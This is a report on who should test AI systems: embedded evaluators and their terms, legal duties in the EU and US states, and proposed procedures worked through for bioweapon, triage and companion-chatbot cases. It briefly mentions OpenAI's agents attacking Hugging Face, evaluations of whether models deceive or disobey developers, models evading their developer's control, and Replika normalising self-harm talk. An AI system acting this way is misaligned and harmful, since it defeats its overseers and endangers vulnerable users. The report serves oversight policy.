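As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters. The companies worried that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators new to it. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

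Evidence about a model's safety can also be a trade secret. If a tester concludes that a model has more knowledge of virology than its score indicates, the reason may be in the training data, which the developer least wants its competitors to see.

METR's first results from Anthropic show that an embedded evaluator can publicly disagree with its host on an important point. Anthropic's August risk report had assessed the dangers of AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

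METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Reuters had described the permitted redactions as narrowly defined, but for this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR lists what it had to leave out and is allowed to say whether its conclusions depended on it. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and where the gaps are, but they have to trust its judgement of much of the evidence.

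Refusing payment doesn't remove the pressure either, because an evaluator may still need the developer's permission for its next evaluation. METR and Redwood Research examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. They said they had also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Reuters reports that they also said their judgement calls in drafting were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

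An academic team that buys an ordinary account, by contrast, has less access but more independence. The Icahn researchers saw only ChatGPT Health's answers, but OpenAI had no right to approve their staff or cut anything from their paper. This arrangement may be better for many medical and legal harms, since the answers contain most of the evidence. However, the testing happens after the product is released, which is too late for the first users.

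### OpenAI's October dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

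OpenAI, by contrast, says an internal investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their public letter described. In a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

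Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this, because the company has not published the evidence and the researchers say they haven't seen it. Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but that has not happened so far, and in November OpenAI announced new work with METR. The researchers' other worry, that colleagues would now be afraid to talk to outsiders, is harder to check. It may also matter more, because an evaluator with six weeks and thousands of transcripts relies on employees to point out where the problems are.

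The November terms limit that kind of help. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

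### Minimum conditions and the AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have proposed some standards of their own. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter dated 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. By October it had more than 200 signatories. It asks for at least five things:

1. The developer doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and doesn't make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluator has full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
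2. The developer embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. The developer can redact only to protect a few interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety, and only within a time limit. Evaluators can also speak directly to its board.
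4. The developer can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have reason to believe their funding will survive them.
5. Evaluators get the access that highly privileged employees have for similar work, including private conversations with staff.

The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. AEF-1 is the forum's own set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. METR, SecureBio and Transluce adopted it early. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it works under at OpenAI, so readers will be able to see which of the standard's requirements OpenAI met.

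None of the autumn arrangements clearly meets all of the letter's conditions. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to conflict with the first. Transluce takes no payment, but writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the fifth, but METR had to withhold much of its evidence. The conditions are demanding, and the people who wrote them would benefit from better terms, but they would also be the ones to suffer if a developer dropped them over an unwelcome report.

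The fourth condition is the hardest to meet while developers pay evaluators directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this arrangement to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted, Jefferson Public Radio reports. She suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. This resembles the central pool in Gujarat, and someone other than the developers would have to decide who gets the work.

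Developers and evaluators have also discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but in a sector this small it would leave fewer evaluators to choose from and make it harder for one team to compare two companies' models.

Most of the embedded work concerns whether models deceive or disobey their developers. The main exception is SecureBio's review of chemical and biological risks, and SecureBio works under some of the most restrictive terms. The teams announced so far include no physicians or lawyers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A developer could meet every condition in the letter for its tests of deception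 and still release a model whose medical advice nobody independent had checked.

### Why developers still have to test

Developers should still test their own models. A developer can test a new version the day it exists, while an outside team is still agreeing the scope of its testing. The developer can also see in detail why an error happened. If a triage model misses heart attacks described in slang, an outside team can only report the misses and wait for a fix, but the developer can check whether such messages appeared in the training data, add some, retrain the model and test it again the following week.

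Outsiders also build on the developer's tests. METR's review started from Anthropic's risk report, and Transluce is examining evaluations that OpenAI designed. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessments as a supplement to the company's own. OpenAI has an interest in that view, but a developer that left all the testing to others would have little idea what to fix, and could avoid learning about awkward problems by not looking for them.

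A developer that tests to find faults wants bad results early, when faults are easier to fix. The conflict of interest becomes serious when the same team has to tell the public, or a hospital, that the model is good enough. At that point, an outside tester could run the model on messages the developer has never seen and publish the result, good or bad. The developer could then use the failures to improve the next version, and the outside tester would need new messages to test it.

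## Who must test by law and who can stop a release

A test protects patients only if someone acts on the result. Suppose a test shows, two weeks before launch, that the hospital group's triage system labels one emergency in five as routine. What happens next depends on who ran the test and what power they have.

### What each tester can do with a bad result

The developer has the most options. It can delay the model, retrain it, add a filter or bar some uses. It can also stop another company's product, as OpenAI did when it cut off the maker of the Kumma teddy bear. But it may release the model anyway and keep the test results to itself.

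The deployer can decline to launch the model, or launch it with a nurse rereading every routine message. Either choice protects its own patients, but another hospital can start using the same model the same day.

A third party can report its findings to the company and, if its contract allows, to the public, but it can't delay a release itself. The Icahn team's findings about ChatGPT Health put OpenAI under pressure but did not oblige it to change the product.

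A public body can forbid a release only where a law gives it that power, and most government institutes that test models lack it. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests models by agreement with their developers and isn't a regulator.

Laws can require a test of the model, a test for a particular harm, or an audit of whether the company followed its own procedures. A company could pass the audit even if its model misses heart attacks, as long as its procedures don't mention heart attacks.

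### The EU makes developers test the most powerful models

The EU AI Act requires the "provider", its word for the developer, to test general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The article doesn't list the harms to test for or require an outside tester.

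The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks. Missed heart attacks and invented court cases aren't among the four, so a developer would test for them under the code only if it decided they were systemic.

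The code also requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own testers, with two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model that has already gone through the full assessment.
- The developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find qualified evaluators. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

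The developer initially judges whether an exception applies. The second exception could matter a good deal for biological weapons testing, because so few organisations can do it.

Developers don't need the European Commission's approval to release a model. Signatories to the code agree to hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable, and the Commission can intervene if they don't. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

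### Some deployers have to test before use

Among organizations that deploy AI, US federal agencies have one of the clearest duties to test it. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to write an impact assessment. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The tests must reflect the results the agency expects in practice. An agency that can't see the model's code or data must still test it, either by querying the model and checking the answers or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.

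A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs would therefore probably have to test a triage system on messages like those its own patients send. The memorandum doesn't apply to private hospitals. An agency that can't meet the requirements has to stop using the AI unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver, so the power to stop a launch stays inside the agency that wants the system.

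Banking regulators took a similar approach in 2011. In guidance issued that year, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency expected banks to validate the models they used, including those bought from vendors who kept the details secret. Banks remained responsible for the models they bought, and were expected to ask the vendor for its test results and then compare the model's predictions with what happened to their own customers.

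The EU requires some deployers to write an assessment, which they can complete without testing the system. Article 27 of the AI Act applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before they first use certain high-risk systems, they have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk, so a public hospital using AI for triage would have to describe whom the system affects, what harm it could do, who oversees it and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong.

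The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it. A hospital that builds its own triage system on someone else's model could count as the provider, and would then have to test the system.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as triage and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

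A deployer with a duty to test may still lack the information to do it. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data from its automated system. The agency failed to provide all the data the state's auditor general requested on time, which delayed the audits. Kalkar and colleagues want any law that requires independent testing to also require developers to share information with whoever evaluates the deployed system. Article 53 of the EU Act partly does this by requiring model providers to inform the companies that build on their models.

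### New York City's hiring audits

New York City makes deployers of automated hiring tools responsible for testing but requires third parties to do it. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

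The law names a particular harm, which most AI laws don't. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

Few employers have published the required documents. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

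That doesn't mean more than 370 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company broke the law, decided that the law didn't apply, or had no tool to audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology says the law was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

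Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, also warns that companies may test only for show, but she says strong legal requirements can prevent this. New York's experience fits both views, because its law was mandatory but easy to avoid. Requiring every employer above a certain size to say publicly whether it used a covered tool would at least show which ones had decided they were exempt.

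### Illinois requires audits of procedures

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. California's and New York's laws on the most powerful models don't require such audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Illinois law applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, and the audits begin in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

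Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this requirement relatively modest because the auditor doesn't evaluate what the model can do or whether its safeguards are good enough. For example, a developer that promised only one easy virology test could pass the audit by running that test.

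The engrossed text of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, shows how narrow the subject is. A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident also has to be one of three kinds:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
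- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot wrongly told thousands of heart attack patients to stay at home, this definition wouldn't cover it.

The definition also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. A virologist would have to judge whether laboratory advice is already available in this way, but the bill doesn't require audit firms to have a virologist. It requires them to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, meaning the most powerful ones.

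The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. When the developer releases a new model, it must also state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, though it could comply by stating that none did.

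A bad audit doesn't stop a release. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer breaks its own framework. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. From January 2027, a large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file before it develops or deploys a frontier model in Illinois, but the bill lists names, addresses, owners and contacts for that statement, not test results.

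### California sets standards for auditors

California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to decide which auditors qualify as independent verification organisations. To qualify, they must show that they can assess the risks of an AI system or model, employ enough technical experts and manage conflicts of interest. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law doesn't require anyone to hire such an organisation before developing, deploying or operating AI.

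SB 813 does offer a reason to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider that an auditor checked the system to a recognised standard, though the audit doesn't decide the case. A hospital that expects to be blamed for missed emergencies might find an audit worth paying for. The law doesn't limit audits to catastrophic risks, so auditors could test a hospital's product, but it doesn't ensure that they will employ clinicians.

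A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to open a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, unregistered people may not sell or carry out the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. If the registry law uses the same definition, university physicians could still test a chatbot's medical advice without registering.

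Governor Gavin Newsom has since brought the work forward. His September executive order calls for the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

California has come closest to requiring specialist audits in the domain of child safety. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) reports that by August 2026, each house of the legislature had passed a bill that would require independent audits of companion chatbots and send the child safety report to the attorney general. Governor Newsom signed a child safety measure called Adam's Law that year. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* describes the law's parental controls and its crisis protocols for suicide and self-harm, but doesn't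 mention audits.

### The California experts' report

In his order, Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should go further. In their report, which he released on 18 November 2026, they recommend that the state set baseline standards and require independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Neither SB 813 nor the Illinois law requires models to be tested.

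The group also wants the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies, so that developers no longer choose who tests them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. That power would apply once there was an emergency, so it would not require a model to pass a test before release.

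The report covers only catastrophic risk, not automated discrimination or threats to children's mental health. Its coauthors argue that a system of credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to evaluate models for other harms. That seems likely for licensing and conflict-of-interest rules, which would be much the same in any field, but less likely for expertise, because hiring virologists and hackers doesn't give a firm expertise in eating disorders.

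These are recommendations, and legislators can't introduce bills based on them until they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would move quickly to put incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. The statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention mandatory testing.

### Federal promises and bills

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate the most powerful models. The government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody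 can enforce it in court. Its reported terms cover how the companies govern themselves and do not require tests for any particular harm.

Kalkar and colleagues list several other measures as of October 2026:

| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Require very large developers to undergo an assessment of catastrophic risks every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce |
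| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Have organisations licensed by CAISI audit frontier models for catastrophic risks twice a year, and override some state AI laws |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Let the state pick up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards, in a voluntary pilot |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Offer a voluntary licence to verification organisations, which choose the risks they assess |
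| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Have a commission study whether such organisations would be useful |

The FRONTIER AI Act has some support from both parties, and in September Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote on it. Both federal proposals concern models and catastrophic risks. Connecticut's pilot is the only measure in the table that focuses on whole systems, where a missed emergency would usually show up, but it is voluntary. A company that takes part can use a favourable result as supporting evidence if someone sues it.

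A draft bill that Anthropic sent to Congress would let the government act only when an evaluation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as one that could cause at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who found a serious but smaller danger could report it, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

### Medical devices: the maker tests and an authority decides

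In medicine, a bad test result can already keep a product off the market. In the US, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software for diagnosing or treating disease, unless the risk is low. The company designs the studies, pays for them and submits the results. The FDA's reviewers can ask for more evidence or refuse permission, and selling the product without the required permission is illegal.

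The amount of evidence a company must provide depends on the device's risk. For many devices, the company has to show that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. For the riskiest, it has to show safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical studies. In the EU, private organisations designated by governments, called notified bodies, assess most of this evidence.

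This arrangement uses the developer's knowledge of its own product and doesn't need a public body large enough to run every test. The company still has an interest in flattering results, but it can't approve its own product. If the test patients for a triage tool all wrote in standard English, a reviewer could ask for messages in Spanish or slang before agreeing to the launch. But reviewers mostly judge what the company shows them, and a product that only has to match an older one may have the same weaknesses.

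A general-purpose chatbot can fall outside this system. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which the FDA judges largely by the company's claims in labels and advertising. A chatbot offered for all kinds of questions doesn't become a device because some users ask about chest pain. OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment, and it didn't need the FDA's permission to release it. If another company used the same model in an app and advertised that the app detects heart attacks, it would have to apply to the FDA before releasing it, even if both products gave the woman with jaw pain the same answer.

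US law also exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, if they can review the reasons and don't rely mainly on the software. A tool that suggests a diagnosis to a physician might qualify. The hospital group's triage system probably wouldn't, because it sorts the messages before a nurse or physician sees them. If it labels a message about a heart attack as routine at ten in the evening, no professional reviews its reasons until morning.

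## Procedures for assigning tests, worked through on three cases

Few laws specify who should write a test for a particular harm, who should run it and who should judge the result. Two papers offer procedures for deciding. Stein and colleagues base theirs on how other industries arrange audits, and Thurnherr and colleagues adapt the idea to developing tests for AI models.

### Stein and colleagues' three steps

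Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes. Eight are American: civil aircraft, medical software, radio-frequency devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth covers large online platforms in the EU. They found that public bodies do more of the auditing where it is more critical, and they turned this into a procedure:

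1. Ask how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the harm to outsiders could be severe, the risk is uncertain, the audit involves sensitive information, or the company's claims are expensive to verify. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. A company should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risk well and the test is standardised.
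2. Ask who can do the audit efficiently. This depends on how many audits there will be and how rare the skills are. Private firms can take on a large volume of audits that don't involve sensitive information.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose independence, staff, skills and access fit the first two answers.

To compare industries, they rated each one low, medium or high on seven factors, using public data as proxies, such as salaries for the rarity of the skills. With the ratings counted as 1, 2 and 3, the average was 1.43 for radio devices and 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity. For advanced AI it could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, which covers most of the range between those two industries and extends above it. The procedure can therefore be used to decide who should do a particular test, but not who should audit AI in general.

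They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing for critical risks when the tests need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public oversight could run black-box benchmarks and most audits of a company's governance and security.

The procedure has a weak basis because Stein and colleagues describe who does the auditing but don't measure whether it works. They assume that an arrangement works if it suits the industry's conditions, and credit ratings show why that is risky. The industry's potential harm is rated low, based on a risk register's entry for a technical failure at a bank. But Kalkar and colleagues recount that banks could shop around for a top rating before the 2008 financial crisis, so copying that arrangement because it exists would mean copying a known failure.

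### Thurnherr and colleagues' two questions

Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who is capable of developing a test, and then who among those is suitable. They announce nine criteria, but their criteria sections number only eight:

| About the risk | About the method |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | Access to the model |
| Sensitive information and security clearances | Cost of developing the test |
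| Urgency | Skill in the testing method |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | How easily others can verify that the test works |

The criteria can conflict. If a harm could come soon and nobody has a good test for it, the proposed procedure would assign the work to whoever can do it fastest. If neither companies nor third parties have a strong enough reason to prevent the harm, it would give the government a larger role.

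The choice among capable candidates depends on who would be fastest or most efficient and who is independent enough, given how important it is to prevent the harm. If a candidate isn't independent, it also depends on whether a public body could detect a faulty test and how long that would take. A developer with a conflict of interest could therefore still write a test if others could easily check it.

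The procedure assigns each test to one of four arrangements: a government institute develops it itself, the institute develops it with contractors, the institute pays third parties to develop it, or the AI company develops it. AI companies can also fund third parties. Thurnherr and colleagues concede that some criteria depend on unsettled questions, such as how large each risk is.

Their procedure mostly covers writing tests rather than running them, although they say the two can be hard to separate. A tester looking for the prompts that get the most out of a model has to run it many times while developing the test.

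### Two more questions

Neither procedure gives the deployer a role. Stein and colleagues leave out audits of products, and Thurnherr and colleagues list government institutes, academics, independent researchers, testing organisations and AI companies. The evidence from hospitals and psychiatrists suggests two questions to add:

- Does the harm depend on the setting of use? If it does, someone has to test the finished product, and the deployer has to supply at least part of the evidence.
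- Is there an agreed ground truth? If there is, an outsider can check the scores, so a biased judge is easier to catch. If there isn't, whoever chooses the judges can influence the result, and neither the developer nor the deployer should choose them alone.

Thurnherr and colleagues work through the biological weapons case, but only for developing the test. The assignments for the other steps in that case, and for every step in the hospital and companion chatbot cases, extend the two procedures and don't come from either paper.

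### Help with a biological weapon

Thurnherr and colleagues split this case by the information involved. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced weapon could require classified material, and they pair the test with near-white-box access. They conclude that government institutes should develop this test in-house, with help from the government's own weapons experts.

A model could also help an attacker by explaining information that is already public. To test for this, they suggest uplift studies, which need biologists but no security clearance. They would have the government fund several third parties, and possibly require AI companies to develop some tests that others can verify, because few people know how to design these studies and there are many uncertain routes to harm.

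They expect an uplift study to be fairly cheap to develop, but running one can be slow. Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks in a laboratory and was still too small to settle the question. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading developer's models, so the next model could be ready before the results of such a trial. Written tests will therefore have to inform most release decisions, with occasional laboratory trials to show what the written scores mean.

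For the classified part, government scientists with clearances write the tasks, government testers run them on a version of the model without safeguards, and the same institute judges the answers. The developer provides access and engineers. Stein and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for critical tests, with a joint team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the developer.

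For the public part, a specialist organisation such as SecureBio writes the questions, and the developer runs them on each new version. Virologists paid by a public body mark a sample of the answers, and an outside laboratory runs occasional trials. The virologists can usually agree on whether an answer is right, but nobody knows how much a model with a given score would help an attacker. The public body should therefore decide in advance which score would cause concern. The developer would have a reason to set that score high.

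Deployers have almost no part in this, because an attacker will look for the product with the weakest safeguards. A company that connects the model to protein-design software may be an exception, because the combination might be able to do things the model alone could not, and the developer may never have tested it.

This assignment fails if the developer refuses access. Many countries also have no leading developer to ask. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers could run the most critical tests for countries without them.

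### The hospital's message sorter

Of the regimes Stein and colleagues studied, medical software is the closest to a system that labels patients' messages "urgent" or "routine". They rate its potential for harm and the cost of verifying it as high, but the sensitivity of the information as low. They estimate that the FDA has about 1,200 staff to evaluate medical devices.

The first step of their procedure might assign the test to a public body, because a missed heart attack can kill. The second step weighs against that, because thousands of hospitals could use such a system, each would need a test on its own patients' messages, and no public body could run all of those tests.

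The two extra questions point to the hospital. The harm depends heavily on the setting, including how patients write and who reads the routine messages at night. There is also a fairly good ground truth, because records often show what happened to the patient. The work could then go like this:

- The hospital's triage nurses and physicians develop the test. They write the harm model, choose old messages and label them without seeing the system's answers. The developer writes a separate set of rare cases, such as heart attacks that look like indigestion.
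- The hospital collects most of the evidence by running the finished system on the old messages, and then on new ones while a nurse reads everything. The developer runs its rare cases on the model alone.
- Physicians who don't answer to the manager buying the system judge the results. A physician from outside the hospital marks a random sample again.

The hospital has a conflict of interest because it wants to launch. Thurnherr and colleagues' question about verification shows why it could still do most of the testing. An outside physician with the message and the patient's record would probably notice if the hospital counted a missed heart attack as a correct answer.

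A small hospital could leave the engineering to a testing firm or its parent hospital system, but its own clinicians would still have to help choose the messages. If the AI system counts as a medical device, the FDA would also judge the maker's evidence before the maker could sell the AI system.

### A companion chatbot and vulnerable users

Suppose a company sells an app in which people talk to an AI companion for months, and the app runs on another company's model. Some users are suicidal, and others are losing touch with reality. The companion might encourage self-harm or confirm a delusion.

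A test of the model alone would miss much of this, because the company gives the friend a personality and a memory. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested a finished app, Replika. Simulated users with set personalities talked to the app in high-risk situations, producing 1,674 dialogues. Replika often mirrored or normalised what they said about self-harm, restricting food, drug use or violent fantasies, when it should have steered them elsewhere. The study did not measure what happened to real users.

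The ground truth is only partly settled. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians using a shared marking scheme generally agreed on which replies to suicidal users were safe, but disagreed on some. For delusions, there is less agreement on the right reply, and nobody has good evidence on how months of use affect people.

The risk is therefore uncertain and hard to verify, so Stein and colleagues' first step calls for an independent tester. But the information isn't classified, and the experts work in clinics and universities, so a public body would do better to appoint clinicians than to hire its own staff of psychiatrists. If no public body took this on, a professional association might.

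The appointed clinicians would write the criteria. The group should include people who disagree about what a good reply is. Other specialists can help. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested several companion apps using a marking scheme reviewed by six experts, including a counselling psychologist and people who work on AI governance. Staff from Singapore's frontline suicide-prevention and mental health services carried out a separate clinical review.

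Before launch, an outside team would run long conversations between simulated users and the finished app. The model's developer could run the same conversations on the model alone to find out whether a fault comes from the model or from the personality the company added. After launch, the company would have to watch for harm, because only it can see how real conversations develop over months.

Clinicians can't read every conversation, so an automated judge could sort them first. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, when the automated judge disagreed with the clinicians, it most often rated a reply they considered best practice as having a high potential for harm. This kind of error wastes the clinicians' time but doesn't let a dangerous reply through. The clinicians could read every conversation the judge flags and a sample of the rest.

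Several clinicians should then judge each conversation separately. In *SAFE-Teen*, the clinicians did not know which chatbot had written the replies or what their colleagues had decided. In that study, scoring one criterion at a time produced more ratings with a clear majority. Where the clinicians still disagree, the report should give each verdict. The public body, not the company, should decide beforehand how many objections would delay the launch.

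### Where the answers differ

The table shows why different testers should handle the three cases. The severity of the harm isn't the reason, since people could die in all of them.

| Step | Biological weapon | Message sorter | Companion chatbot | Main cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop the test | Government scientists for classified information, specialist third parties for public information | The hospital's clinicians, with rare cases from the developer | Clinicians appointed by a public body | Who has the knowledge, and whether it is classified |
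| Collect the evidence | Government testers for the classified part, the developer and an outside laboratory for the rest | The hospital, plus the developer for rare cases | An outside team before launch, the company after it | Whether the harm depends on the setting, and who can see that setting |
| Judge the evidence | A government institute, with outside virologists for the public part | Physicians independent of the purchase, with an outside check | Several appointed clinicians, who report their disagreements | Whether there is an agreed ground truth |

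A change in the facts of a case can change who should do the testing or what access they need. If the developer plans to let people download the model, an attacker could fine-tune it, so the testers of weapons knowledge need to be able to fine-tune it too. If one supplier sells the same message sorter to hundreds of hospitals, the supplier can do much of the testing once, and each hospital can concentrate on what differs in its own setting. If the company behind the companion app also trained the model, nobody outside the company can compare the app with the model on their own, so the outside team needs access to both.

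### Objections to dividing the work

Dividing a test among several organisations can leave gaps. The developer may assume that each hospital checks how the system handles a heart attack without chest pain, while the hospital assumes that the developer did. Gaps can also arise between steps. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that interpreting a result may require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. A physician who doesn't know that the test left out all messages in Spanish may trust the score too much.

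A shared list of harms, with a tester named for each, would reveal such gaps before testing starts. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to write down their plan in advance and to report separately what passed, what failed and what they couldn't assess. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a company couldn't get a pass by withholding information.

Another objection is that a second tester would duplicate work, but how much effort that takes depends on the test. Stein and colleagues collected rough estimates from 11 people who work on AI audits. Running a model through standard benchmarks would take one to three people about a week. For highly critical risks, having experts try to draw out dangerous answers would take 10 to 100 people a month. A second tester can repeat the benchmarks in full, but should probably repeat only a sample of the experts' work. Some repetition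 is worth the effort because it can expose a lenient tester.

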